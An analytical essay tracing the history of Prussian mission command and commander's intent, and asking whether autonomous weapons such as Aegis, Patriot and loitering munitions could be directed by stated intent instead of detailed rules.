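# Mission command and commander's intent as a template for directing autonomous weapons

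## Mission command and autonomous weapons

In mission command, a military commander tells subordinates what to achieve, why, and within what limits, and lets them choose the method. In detailed command, the opposite practice, the commander also prescribes the method. The modern idea of mission command comes from Germany, where soldiers called it Auftragstaktik ("mission tactics"). The United States and Australia, among others, have since written versions of it into their doctrine.

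An autonomous weapon, once activated, finds and attacks targets without further human input. Whoever activates it must first specify what it should attack. Some officers and researchers propose doing this roughly as a general directs a trusted colonel, by stating an intent and some limits instead of giving detailed instructions. How far the comparison holds depends on how mission command works between people, and its history is more complicated than the usual account.

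### The Prussian origins

*Mission Command* (2019), the current edition of the US Army manual ADP 6-0, traces Auftragstaktik to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. According to the manual, Gerhard von Scharnhorst, August von Gneisenau and later Helmuth von Moltke wanted a way to command large armies over wide battlefields. They realized that the officer on the spot often understood the battle better than the general staff did, but that his knowledge was of little use without the authority to act on it.

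In *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, the historian David Stahel says he thinks this account is too direct. He grants that Scharnhorst's reforms gave later thinkers an intellectual starting point, but he dates the real beginning to 1858, half a century after Jena, when Prince William became regent and put Albrecht von Roon, a fairly junior major-general, in charge of reorganising the army. A royal order of 16 December 1858 told generals to oppose "premature intervention by superiors". The prince's reasons had surprisingly little to do with battle. He held that meddling spoiled an officer's "desire, love and joy of service" and kept him from learning independence. It also kept the superior doing his previous job when he should have been growing into the next.

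Prince Friedrich Karl, Roon's former pupil and commander of the III Army Corps, took the order seriously and wrote an essay on its effects. In it he repeated with approval a story about a general who rebuked a staff officer for calmly carrying out an order, telling him that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey.

In the Department of the Army's account, Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, held that a staff can calculate the mobilisation and first concentration of its forces, but that no plan reaches with any certainty past the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Each major battle creates a new situation that requires new decisions. He therefore thought a commander should issue only the most essential orders, which name the main objective and the specific missions but leave out tactical details. He also called the advantage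 of constant personal intervention "largely illusory", because a general who does his subordinates' work ruins their effectiveness and takes on more tasks than he can finish.

Technology also encouraged delegation. Breech-loading rifles made the battlefield far deadlier, so troops gave up the dense column and junior officers had to make more decisions on their own. In the wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870–71, young Prussian officers often moved without waiting for orders, and their initiative several times made up for their superiors' mistakes. The army then adopted the principle in its 1888 field manual. Stahel finds the word Auftragstaktik first used in military publications of the 1890s, about twenty years after the wars that made the practice famous.

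### What the historians warn about

German officers argued over mission command for decades, though admirers of the German army tend to describe it as a settled national habit. On the eve of the battle of Gravelotte in 1870, Lieutenant-General August von Goeben wrote that he kept telling his generals to act independently, which suggests that they often did not. Other commanders suppressed initiative. After the wars, a group of officers whom historians call the "normal-tacticians", including Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski, wanted binding, standardised procedures. An infantry attack depended on bringing mass and firepower to bear together, and they could not see how to do that if every captain improvised. The dispute continued after the 1888 manual, and the principle prevailed only in the drill regulations of 1906, after German officers had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese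 War. One recent study of the First World War suggests that trench warfare diminished the practice again from 1917.

The most useful evidence comes from Marco Sigg, whose German-language study Stahel summarises. Sigg looked at what officers did between the wars of unification and 1945, and he found a split. At the lower tactical levels Auftragstaktik was scarce. In the three Second World War divisions he examined, better radio and the habit of leading from the front let superiors direct their units closely, so subordinates had little room for independent action and little need of it. In 1944 the head of training for a reserve army put the proportion at 5 per cent deviation from orders and 95 per cent adherence. (Those divisions were mostly defending on the Eastern Front in 1942–43, so the finding may not carry over to fast offensives.)

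Senior generals, by contrast, insisted on freedom of action even where it contradicted the intent of their orders. Sigg attributes this to ambition, rivalry and a consistent overestimate of what an attack could achieve. Some claimed, as cover, that they were only following their orders "to destroy the enemy", a purpose broad enough to excuse nearly any action.

Stahel concludes that there was never a golden age of Auftragstaktik, and other historians also criticize the legend. Antulio Echevarria thinks writers in military publications have "greatly abused" the term, and Sigg speaks of "interpretation anarchy". Stahel adds that the German army before 1945 valued the method purely for military effectiveness. The connection to law, ethics and the soldier as a citizen came with the Bundeswehr, the post-war German army.

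Commanders gave subordinates independence partly because communications were poor, and they took much of it back once radio made contact easier.

### How other armies took it up

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. Patterson's *Commander's Intent*, a 1995 staff-college monograph, shows that the idea is much older than FM 100-5, the 1982 field manual commonly credited with bringing it into US Army doctrine. General William T. Sherman studied the Prussian system on a visit to Europe in 1871–72, and Emory Upton followed in 1876. Eben Swift, an instructor at Fort Leavenworth, turned German writing on orders into an American format. The order format in the Army's first formal doctrine, the Field Service Regulations of 1905, included a paragraph for the "Intentions of the Commanding Officer".

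After 1945 the concept faded. In Vietnam few operations involved more than a company, and a battalion commander could hover over the fight in a helicopter and run it by radio. Soldiers called him the "Big Squad Leader in the Sky". Patterson suspects that a commander who can be above every fight sees no reason to explain his purpose beforehand, though he admits he has no direct evidence.

The idea returned when the Army turned its attention to Central Europe, where its opponent matched or exceeded it in numbers. But the 1982 manual mentioned commander's intent only in a section on mission orders. Lieutenant Colonel Huba Wass de Czege had written a fuller definition in a draft, and it reached the published manual in 1986. He took it from the German doctrine of his day and had not read Swift. Patterson calls this a rediscovery; the Army had first borrowed the idea from Germany about ninety years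 earlier.

Australia adopted mission command in the 1990s through American and British advocates, according to a contributor to The Forge, an Australian defence website, who thinks the Australian version lacks an essential part of the German one. A German subordinate may question an order, ask for more time or resources, or set guidance aside when it no longer fits the situation, but Australian military law gives no such latitude. Within NATO, mission command is now part of a shared framework, because the 2019 US manual also implements an alliance agreement on the command of allied land forces.

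### The seven principles

The 2012 edition of the American manual had used "mission command" for a philosophy, a system and a staff function all at once, and the Army admitted that this caused confusion. In 2019 it brought back the older term "command and control" for the general business of directing forces and kept "mission command" for its preferred approach to it. It also added competence to what had been six principles, as Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* notes. The seven, in the order in which the Department of the Army lists them, are:

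- Competence: commanders and subordinates are good at their jobs, and commanders keep checking that this is so.
- Mutual trust: each side is confident that it can rely on the other, a confidence that grows slowly out of shared experience.
- Shared understanding: everyone has a common view of the situation, the purpose and the possible approaches, starting from a common doctrine and professional language.
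- Commander's intent: the commander states briefly what the operation is for and how things should stand at the end.
- Mission orders: the commander's directives give the results to attain and leave out how to attain them.
- Disciplined initiative: subordinates have a duty to act within the intent when their orders no longer fit.
- Risk acceptance: commanders estimate risks and take some of them deliberately, since waiting for perfect information carries risks too.

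A commander can write down and send only two of these, the intent and the mission order. The other five describe people and the relations between them, and soldiers acquire them over years of schooling, exercises and service together. An army that adopted only the two written elements would not be practising mission command.

### Two orders for one task

An invented example shows the difference between the two kinds of order. A battalion has to withdraw through a village, and a platoon of about thirty soldiers must hold off pursuing vehicles at the river.

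A detailed order might read: "Leave the farm at 04:00 by the track east of the wood. Put one machine gun in the mill and the other behind the churchyard wall. Open fire when the first vehicle reaches the bridge. Withdraw at noon by the same track."

A mission order might read: "Keep enemy vehicles from crossing the river near the village until noon, so that the battalion can withdraw along the north road. You have two machine guns and an anti-tank team. Leave the bridge standing, because the division will need it."

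At nine o'clock the enemy finds a ford a kilometre upstream. The lieutenant with the detailed order can follow it exactly and still fail to stop the enemy crossing. This kind of command is called Befehlstaktik in German. Its weakness, according to The Forge, is that the order fixes the means, places, routes and times, so the subordinate has to report and wait for a new order when the situation changes. The lieutenant with the mission order knows that holding the bridge was only a means of stopping the enemy crossing, so he sends the anti-tank team to the ford and reports when he can.

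Because of this freedom, the battalion commander does not know for a while where the anti-tank team is, and if he has asked the artillery to shell the ford, the shells could kill the team. This is the normal-tacticians' objection on a small scale, and American doctrine accepts much of it. The Department of the Army tells subordinates to weigh the benefit of acting against the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation. It also treats control as a matter of degree. In an air assault, the flight and the landing need exact timing, while the ground plan that follows can be much looser. Commanders are to set the level of control case by case, considering among other things their unit's training, the level of trust, legal and ethical ambiguity, and the rules of engagement, which set out when, where and against whom soldiers may use force.

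The Army's own model of a mission order is a letter Ulysses S. Grant wrote to Sherman on 4 April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant told him to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and get as far as he could into the enemy's interior, damaging the resources that fed the war. Grant offered no plan of campaign and said he would "leave you free to execute it in your own way", but he asked to see Sherman's plan as soon as possible. Sherman replied on 10 April with the plan and with the purpose in his own words, including a promise to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against anyone else. Officers today would call such a reply a back-brief, in which the subordinate explains how he understands the task and means to carry it out, so that the commander can catch a misunderstanding before it does any harm.

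### What makes a weapon autonomous

The most widely used definition comes from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The category includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, if they can attack without further input. The 2012 version had "human operator" instead of "operator", according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, but was otherwise nearly the same.

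An autonomous weapon picks its own targets. A remotely piloted drone also has nobody on board, but a person picks its targets from a distance, even if software steadies the flight or marks objects on the screen. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) places AI-assisted systems between the two. In these systems, software tracks targets and may recommend an attack, but an operator decides whether to fire.

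On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to a *New York Times* investigation reported by Outlook India, operators directed the drone towards the station and software then chose the object to hit, probably the propane tanks. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer and what appeared to be visual-recognition software in the wreckage. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a case near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which ten drones killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. His confidence should be treated with some caution because he makes the drones.

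The definition of autonomous weapons may change. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means. In early June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, according to a Bloomberg story published in Spanish by Formosa Deportiva as *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. In September 2026, countries agreed on basic elements of a definition ahead of a United Nations conference scheduled for November in Geneva.

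### Whether a machine can be the subordinate

The American definition depends on when the operator can stop intervening, not on what instructions the operator gave beforehand. Many autonomous weapons compare what their sensors detect, such as heat, shape or speed, with a target profile that someone defined in advance. Together with a box on the map and a time limit, that profile amounts to a detailed and very literal order. A weapon can therefore be fully autonomous in the directive's sense and still have none of the freedom that Grant gave Sherman. To operate under mission command, it would need to receive a purpose, choose a method to serve it, and recognise when the method no longer served the purpose.

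Moltke would have recognised the pressure to delegate. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a reprint of the Bloomberg story, quotes a passage on how the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. On 30 September the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a four-star command for autonomous and robotic forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

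However, Moltke argued for delegation both because the commander could not keep up with events and because someone further down could be trusted to understand what he wanted. Speed supports only the first reason. The Department of the Army bases trust on "professional competence, character, and commitment". Engineers can test a machine for competence, at least at some tasks, but it is much less clear what would replace character and commitment, or the years of common training that short orders rely on. It is therefore an open question whether a machine can be a subordinate in Moltke's sense or only a very fast executor of detailed orders.

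## How autonomous weapons are directed today, and the case for directing them by intent

Weapons that find their own targets are about eighty years old. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, dates the first combat use of an autonomous, radar-guided anti-ship bomb to 1945. Systems in service today mostly follow detailed orders that people write before the fight, and they carry out those orders literally. The orders for the US Navy's Aegis system, for example, can be elaborate.

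### Aegis and its doctrine statements

Aegis, which the Navy first fielded in 1983, is the combat system on more than eighty American warships. It connects a ship's radar to its weapons through a computer called Command and Decision. The computer responds to approaching objects according to rules that the Navy calls doctrine statements, which are unrelated to doctrine in the sense of a field manual. Each statement tells the computer how to respond if a radar contact has certain features.

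*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) lists the features of a contact that a statement can test. The features are the contact's range, bearing, altitude and map coordinates, its course and speed, whether it is closing, and how near to the ship it will pass. A statement can also test whether the contact is in the air, on the surface or under water, its identity, and how it answered the ship's identification signal, a coded radio query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically.

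In plain English, a made-up statement might read: "If an air contact is within fifteen miles, below two hundred feet, faster than five hundred knots, heading for this ship and not answering as a friend, engage it automatically."

The word "automatically" is one choice among several. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes four settings:

- Manual: sailors carry out the engagement themselves.
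- Semi-Auto: the computer works out part of the firing solution, and a sailor decides whether to fire.
- Auto SM: the computer does more of the work, but a sailor must still act before a missile leaves.
- Auto-Special: the computer fires at anything that meets the statement's conditions unless somebody stops it.

A captain can apply different settings to different threats at the same time, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning.

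The rules take months to prepare. Before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the coming missions and the weapons that potential enemies have in the region, then drafts rules for the captain to approve. The crew groups the rules into packages, such as one for a quiet patrol and another for a "saturation" attack, in which more missiles arrive than the ten or twelve people on watch could handle by hand. When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew disables the weapons with a keyed switch that cuts the voltage to the launchers, then switches on the rules to see whether anything in the local traffic would trigger them. Only the captain may activate the rules for real, or delegate that authority in writing to the officer on watch.

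Scharre watched a crew run through the settings in a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. In Auto-Special, the missile launched within a few seconds of the officer turning the key. The officer turned the key back right after the launch. In a last demonstration, the crew destroyed their own missile in flight.

Scharre calls these rules the embodiment of the captain's intent, with good reason, since the captain's wishes determine them. In mission command terms, though, a doctrine statement is a detailed order. The captain's purpose might be to protect the ship without hitting an airliner. The board translates that purpose into ranges, speeds and altitudes, and only those numbers go into the computer, so a person has to notice if they stop serving the purpose.

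### Cases that nobody foresaw

When something unexpected happens, such rules can make the computer do the opposite of what the captain would have wanted. A damaged friendly aircraft with a dead transponder might fly home low and fast, straight towards the ship. It meets every condition in the invented statement above, so the computer fires. If an enemy instead sends a cheap drone at ninety knots, the drone is too slow to meet the speed condition, and the computer does nothing unless another statement covers it.

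The Army's Patriot air-defence batteries went wrong in the first way in Iraq in 2003, when they shot down two friendly aircraft, an American F-18 and a British Tornado. Operators chose from a handful of modes, and designers and testers had written the rules for those modes years earlier. The Army expected heavy missile attacks, so it had trained operators to trust the software. Montgomery recounts that in the first thirty days of the war, the batteries faced nine engagements with ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The people in charge had missed some of the problems and neglected the rest. Testing had already shown that the software could mistake an aircraft for a type of missile that homes on radars, and Scharre thinks the Army could have prevented the Tornado's loss by correcting such known problems.

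But detailed rules can do better than human judgement in cases that somebody foresaw. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for a fighter, and the captain gave the order to fire. The airliner was on its normal commercial route and sending its identification signal. Scharre argues that well-written doctrine statements would have kept the ship from firing. His claim is counterfactual but plausible, because a computer would have kept reading the altitude and transponder code correctly while the crew was overwhelmed.

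Unforeseen cases are harder to prepare for. The Aegis crews test their rules with the weapons disabled, which teaches them how the rules work in peacetime traffic, but wartime traffic would be different. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's review of the Patriot shootdowns, told Scharre that "what nails you is the unexpected and the surprises".

Accounts also differ on how well crews understand their own rules. Scharre, relying heavily on the head of the Navy's Aegis training centre, describes people who build, test and master them. Montgomery, a Navy commander who interviewed Aegis operators for her paper, found that they did not trust the system enough to let it fire on its own, partly because they did not fully understand how the rules interacted and partly because a turbulent atmosphere or a cluttered coastline can make a radar show objects that are not there. Her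 interviews are few, but the point about interaction is plausible because a ship with dozens of conditional rules has many possible overlaps, and each new rule adds more.

### What a loitering munition is told

A loitering munition is a small flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. One is the Israeli Harpy, which *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) gives as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon. The Harpy hunts air defences by searching for radar signals that match a stored list and diving into the source. Its orders, in outline a target type, an area and a time limit, are much shorter than those of an Aegis ship.

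The target type defines what the weapon treats as a target. The commander wants to destroy enemy air defences, and the munition searches for certain radar signals, which usually come from them. The munition cannot determine from the signal who is operating the radar or what is next to it.

The choice of area partly compensates for what the munition cannot detect. The commander picks an area where, as far as anyone knows at launch, any such signal comes from the enemy and no civilians are close to its source. Much of the human judgement in the attack goes into choosing this area, and the munition cannot check that judgement.

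The time limit determines how old that judgement can be when the weapon attacks. If a munition can circle for two hours, an attack at the end of that time relies on a two-hour-old picture of the ground. A shorter limit reduces both the risk that something has changed and the chance of finding a target.

Suppose the commander sent the munition so that bombers could pass unseen, and the radar crew, fearing an attack, switch their set off. The bombers get through, so the munition has served its purpose without hitting anything, but it keeps circling. If the crew switch the radar back on an hour after the bombers have gone home, it attacks. A human pilot who knew about the bombers would probably have asked for a new task. Or suppose an ambulance station has moved in beside the radar since launch. A pilot might see it and turn away, but the munition was programmed to look only for the radar signal.

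Other weapons divide the choice of target between person and machine differently. In the two-stage munitions CNAS describes, a person chooses a group of targets, a carrier releases smaller munitions above the group, and each smaller munition picks one target within it. According to Michael, the US Air Force's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile recognises warships by comparing images, infrared and radar readings with stored profiles. Better recognition makes the target type more precise, but it gives the missile no information about the purpose of sinking the ship.

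Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points to an advantage of this literalness. Older systems such as Aegis and Patriot run on plain if-then code, so engineers can in principle specify their behaviour completely. Replacing such rules with a stated intent would leave engineers able to specify less of a system's behaviour.

### The argument for intent

The proposal rests on three practical problems: enemies jam radio links, engagements outrun human reactions, and one person cannot instruct hundreds of vehicles.

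Jamming is the most immediate of them. An operator who steers a drone by radio loses control of it when the enemy blocks the signal. Matthew Corbett's "Commander's Intent for Machines", in Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers* (2026), proposes doing what armies do with soldiers who are out of contact, which is to give the machine the overall goal so that it can work out new tasks when the old ones no longer fit. The article treats the key tasks (the main things a force must do to reach the end state) as the most important part of an American intent statement for this purpose, even though they are the part that most resembles a list of instructions.

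The chapter *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes the idea in its title as an alternative to direct human control of weapons. It raises the same worry, that an intelligent enemy will look for the weak point in any arrangement that needs a constant, high-capacity link. It concludes that the machine should hold the authority to make local decisions.

However, a Harpy doesn't need a link either. Jamming is a reason to build weapons that can keep operating without one, but detailed orders already make that possible. A stated intent helps only when the link is down and the situation has also changed, as it had for the lieutenant whose enemy found a ford upstream.

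The argument from speed has a similar gap. Montgomery opens her paper with a fictional attack on the destroyer USS Nitze in the South China Sea. Missiles come in at three times the speed of sound, and the crew has less than five seconds to respond when the alarm sounds. The ship is lost because the captain, following normal peacetime practice, has set Aegis to wait for permission. Montgomery concludes that policymakers who insist on human judgement have made outdated assumptions about how much time there will be. Hepworth and colleagues add that requiring a human to approve each step removes the speed that was the reason for using the machine. Both points support letting a machine fire without asking, but neither shows that it needs to understand the purpose of its mission. Auto-Special already fires without asking, using if-then rules.

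That leaves numbers, which seems to be the strongest of the three. If an operator needs thirty seconds to give one vehicle its instructions, two hundred vehicles take an hour and forty minutes, and by then the first instructions are probably out of date. The operator could send all two hundred the same order in a moment. But identical orders waste the vehicles, since they would all search the same field. What the operator wants is to say once what the group should achieve and have the vehicles divide the work, and divide it again when some of them are shot down. It is hard to write that as a fixed set of conditions, because the number of possible situations grows so quickly. (The Pentagon has run a competition for "orchestrator" software that would do this kind of translation.)

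The US Army has made this case publicly. Defense One's *The Army wants drones that understand ‘commander’s intent’* (October 2025) reported that a draft strategy for unmanned aircraft would focus on "universal interoperability and autonomy". The Army wants cheap drones that fly themselves and do not need a whole fire team of roughly four soldiers to launch them. The draft also called for a new career field and advanced training. Reim's Aviation Week article on the same ambition, *How AI-Powered Smart Helmets Might Change Drone Warfare*, starts with Grant's letter to Sherman, which the Army manual uses as its model of a mission order.

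An older research programme, Command of Robotic Systems, had a more modest aim. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams*, engineers wanted to fit robots into the cycle of "intent, trust and understanding" so that operating them would not take most of a soldier's attention. A soldier who is looking at a controller is not looking for the enemy, which is a good reason to want simpler instructions even for a single robot. The Army would like a drone that can understand an intent, but none of these statements shows that a drone can.

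Michael argues from doctrine in a monograph dated 21 May 2020, which applies the seven principles of mission command to lethal autonomous weapons. He wrote it as an Air Force major at the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies. He observes that the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not clearly define them, and that enemies trying to cut communications make it even less clear what levels are appropriate. He reasons that armies already have a tested method for acting under that kind of uncertainty and should use it. He calls the principles "a wise approach for employing lethal autonomous weapons" because they keep the commander as the final decision-maker and make trust central.

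As evidence that trust is the obstacle, he cites a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider of the soldiers and airmen who call in air strikes. Respondents considered unmanned aircraft riskier and less trustworthy than manned ones, though those with more experience of unmanned aircraft viewed them more favourably. The survey was limited, and because it covered unmanned aircraft in general, it is only indirect evidence about weapons that choose their own targets.

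Michael's thesis can be read in two ways. The first is that the principles should guide the people who employ the weapons, so commanders should be competent with them, share an understanding of the plan with their staff, and accept risks deliberately. This is sensible and unlikely to draw objections. The second is that the weapon could take the subordinate's place, receiving the commander's intent and using initiative to carry it out. This claim is much bolder, and showing that the principles are useful to commanders doesn't support it.

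### The British definition

For some years the British Ministry of Defence included the ability to act on intent in its definition of autonomy. Its 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft and a fuller 2017 publication described an autonomous system as one capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction. The system would use that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose among alternatives and take appropriate action to bring about a desired state, without depending on human oversight. An automated system, by contrast, followed a set of rules and gave predictable results.

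The British definition of an autonomous weapon more or less describes a good lieutenant. By this standard Aegis is automated even in Auto-Special, and so is the Harpy, because neither understands intent. Under the American definition both can count as autonomous. The British government could therefore promise never to build fully autonomous weapons without ruling out anything that anyone could make at the time.

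In April 2018, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence objected that the definition was clearly out of line with those of most other governments. It thought this limited Britain's role in international talks, where other delegations were discussing weapons that already existed or soon would, and asked the government to bring the wording closer to that of other governments. By December 2023, when another Lords committee reported on AI in weapon systems, the government had no operational definition. That committee was surprised and urged the government to adopt one that would remain valid as the technology changed.

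The committees objected to using the definition in law and diplomacy, where it was so demanding that it excluded the weapons people were worried about. But the old British wording describes quite accurately what the US Army said it wanted in 2025.

### Bunker's assessment

Bunker (2020), in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, asks whether a machine could be the subordinate in mission command. He starts from the premise that mission command is "solely meant for human-to-human" command. "No military theorists imagined armed robot systems," he writes in a passage that the paper's publisher, the Association of the United States Army, quotes in its notice of the work.

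He then goes through the seven principles. Viher (2020), a Croatian brigadier who reviewed the paper for the journal *Strategos*, sets out the reasons behind each verdict:

| Principle | Carries over to machines? | Bunker's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Programmers can express the ability to act effectively as an algorithm |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | A machine can calculate the possible outcomes |
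| Shared understanding | In part | A machine can share a logical picture of the situation but not a moral one |
| Commander's intent | In part | Only where the problem is mathematically well defined |
| Mission orders | In part | Only where the problem is mathematically well defined |
| Disciplined initiative | In part | Only where the problem is mathematically well defined |
| Mutual trust | No | Trust is emotional and grows out of shared experience |

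The partial verdicts rest on a comparison between war and games. Computers had beaten people at chess, go and poker, where the rules are fixed and a program can calculate and compare outcomes. Bunker thinks war is too complex for that, and that people adapt better in it, sometimes by changing what the contest is about. For example, a losing side might provoke its opponent's fast machines into killing civilians, so that a previously passive population turns against that opponent. A program that counted destroyed targets would still record the attack as a success.

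Bunker does the same with a list of seven qualities, and concludes that competence and communication carry over to machines while character, courage, commitment, compassion and confidence do not. These conclusions rest on argument rather than measurement, so he reasonably recommends simulations, exercises and war games to test how people and machines work together.

Six years later, Hepworth and colleagues reproduce his verdicts in a table comparing the principles of several Western armies, and mostly accept them. They are more hopeful about shared understanding, where they think careful design of the interface between person and machine could overcome some of the difficulty. They say trust is not mutual, because a commander can gain confidence in how a machine behaves, as with any reliable equipment, but the machine does not gain confidence in the commander.

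The "in part" verdicts depend on the state of software in 2020, and Bunker expected that new technology might change them. Software that handles loosely worded problems better would move the verdicts on intent, orders and initiative closer to "yes". Better performance would not change the verdict on trust in the same way, because that verdict depends on what kind of thing a machine is.

The two "yes" verdicts look too generous. Patriot was competent against the missile attacks its designers expected, but much less so in a sky with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. A machine's competence holds for the conditions in which it was tested, and a commander who relies on it needs to know what those were. On risk acceptance, a computer can estimate that a shot has a three per cent chance of hitting a friendly aircraft. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the shot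 is for and what the ship stands to lose, and doctrine leaves that decision to the commander. On an Aegis ship, the captain makes it in advance by choosing the conditions and the setting, and the machine applies the level of risk the captain has accepted.

### Whether the same technology will end mission command

By contrast, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control: The End of Auftragstaktik?*, expect automation to move militaries away from mission command (Auftragstaktik).

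Simonetti and Tripodi argue that modern networks remove the old reason for delegation, which was that a general could not see or reach most of his troops. A commander or a head of government can now watch a distant patrol on a screen and speak to it with little delay. Western doctrine still praises mission command, but they point out that armies have built their command systems to control the battlefield in detail from distant headquarters. They compare the older kind of commander to a coach who guides the team, and the newer kind to a chess player who moves every piece.

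Long-range weapons add to the pressure. If a remote pilot can carry out an attack, there is less need to send ground forces, and so less need for headquarters near the fighting that have their own authority. The level of command between the politicians and the troops may lose its purpose. Simonetti and Tripodi worry that leaders who can act so quickly and directly will bypass their staffs, and may even start preventive wars because they have the means. The concern about preventive wars is speculative, but there are precedents for the earlier steps. German divisional commanders took back control when radio improved, and American battalion commanders did so from helicopters in Vietnam.

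This seems to contradict the case for intent. One side expects new technology to force commanders to delegate, while the other expects it to let them stop delegating. Part of the disagreement is about communications. Simonetti and Tripodi describe armies whose networks work, while Corbett and Hepworth and colleagues describe armies whose enemies have jammed their networks. Both conditions can occur in the same war, even on the same day. The risk is that an army trains with good links, gets used to central control, and then loses the links in battle when its junior officers have had little practice at deciding for themselves.

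The two claims also concern different subordinates, the drones and the officers who now direct them. In a brigade with two hundred drones, captains and lieutenants currently decide where the drones go. If software could turn a stated intent into tasks for every drone, the brigade commander could state that intent once, and the junior officers would have nothing left to decide. The commander would be delegating a great deal to the machines, which resembles mission command, but for the officers in between it would be the centralisation that Simonetti and Tripodi fear. Both predictions could therefore come true together, and the success of intent-driven weapons might end mission command among people.

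The history of Aegis and Patriot suggests this outcome is avoidable. The Pentagon considered developing the two as one system in the late 1960s, and Montgomery calls them "extraordinarily similar". Yet the Navy lets each ship's captain approve the rules and decide when to switch them on, and the officer Scharre interviewed had served eighteen years before he took command of a ship. The Army left the rules to designers far from any battlefield, and a twenty-two-year-old second lieutenant just out of training made the decision in the first Patriot shootdown.

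## What an intent statement contains and how well subordinates understand it

Researchers have tested only a few times whether intent works well between people, though proposals to direct weapons by intent tend to assume that it does. In a US Army experiment published in 2000, when something unexpected happened, officers did what their commander wanted in a third to a half of cases. The intent statement they worked from was short, usually a paragraph in a much longer order.

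### Purpose, key tasks and end state

An American intent statement has key tasks between the purpose and the end state, according to *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014). For the platoon at the river, the battalion commander might write: "We are holding the river so that the battalion can get away along the north road. Enemy vehicles must not cross before noon, and the bridge must stay standing. By the afternoon the whole battalion, including the platoon, is north of the wood."

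The three sentences give the purpose, the key tasks and the end state, in that order, and each helps with a different surprise. The key task covers the ford upstream. If the battalion gets away by ten o'clock, he knows from the purpose that holding on until noon would achieve nothing. He knows from the end state that the commander wants the platoon back, so he should not sacrifice it to stop one last vehicle.

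The 1993 edition of the Army's main operations manual added that leaders two levels below the commander must understand the statement. A battalion commander therefore writes for the platoon leaders and the captains between them. *Initiative and Intent* (Ryan, 1997) describes the same rule from the subordinate's side. Commanders work out their own mission by starting with the mission, concept and intent of the headquarters two levels up. A lieutenant who has lost contact with his captain can then still reason from what the battalion needs. The statement also has to make sense to perhaps a dozen people who were not in the room when the commander wrote it.

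### The dispute over method

American officers have never fully agreed on what an intent statement should contain. In the 1990s, students at two Army schools gave different answers: two elements, five elements, or purpose plus method plus end state. The dispute is mostly about method, meaning how the force will do the job.

The 1993 manual said the intent was not a summary of the concept of operations, the part of an order that describes how the units will work together. It also warned that long accounts of how the commander sees the fight tend to inhibit subordinates' initiative. But the Army was still teaching commanders to include method in the intent, according to *Communication Of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (2000), by Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer teaching at West Point, and David Woods, who studied complex control systems at Ohio State University. Ryan traces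 part of the confusion to the 1905 regulations. He distinguishes "intent", the broad aim, from "intentions", the plan for achieving it, and complains that doctrine writers have used the two words interchangeably ever since.

The argument for including method in an intent statement is that it helps units coordinate. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his brigades a target, a direction and 48 hours, and told them not to ask for more men or vehicles. At one point a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later blamed a lack of strong control. A unit that knows how its neighbours plan to fight can at least predict where they will be. However, the concept of operations already contains that information, so repeating it in the intent statement adds little.

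The argument against including method in an intent statement is that it gives subordinates a route when they need to know the goal. Shattuck and Woods borrow this distinction from artificial intelligence, where the solution to a problem can be either a route or a state to reach. A detailed method gives one route to the end state, and a contingency plan adds another for an obstacle that somebody expected. If an unexpected obstacle appears, neither route helps, and the subordinate needs to know the range of outcomes the commander would accept.

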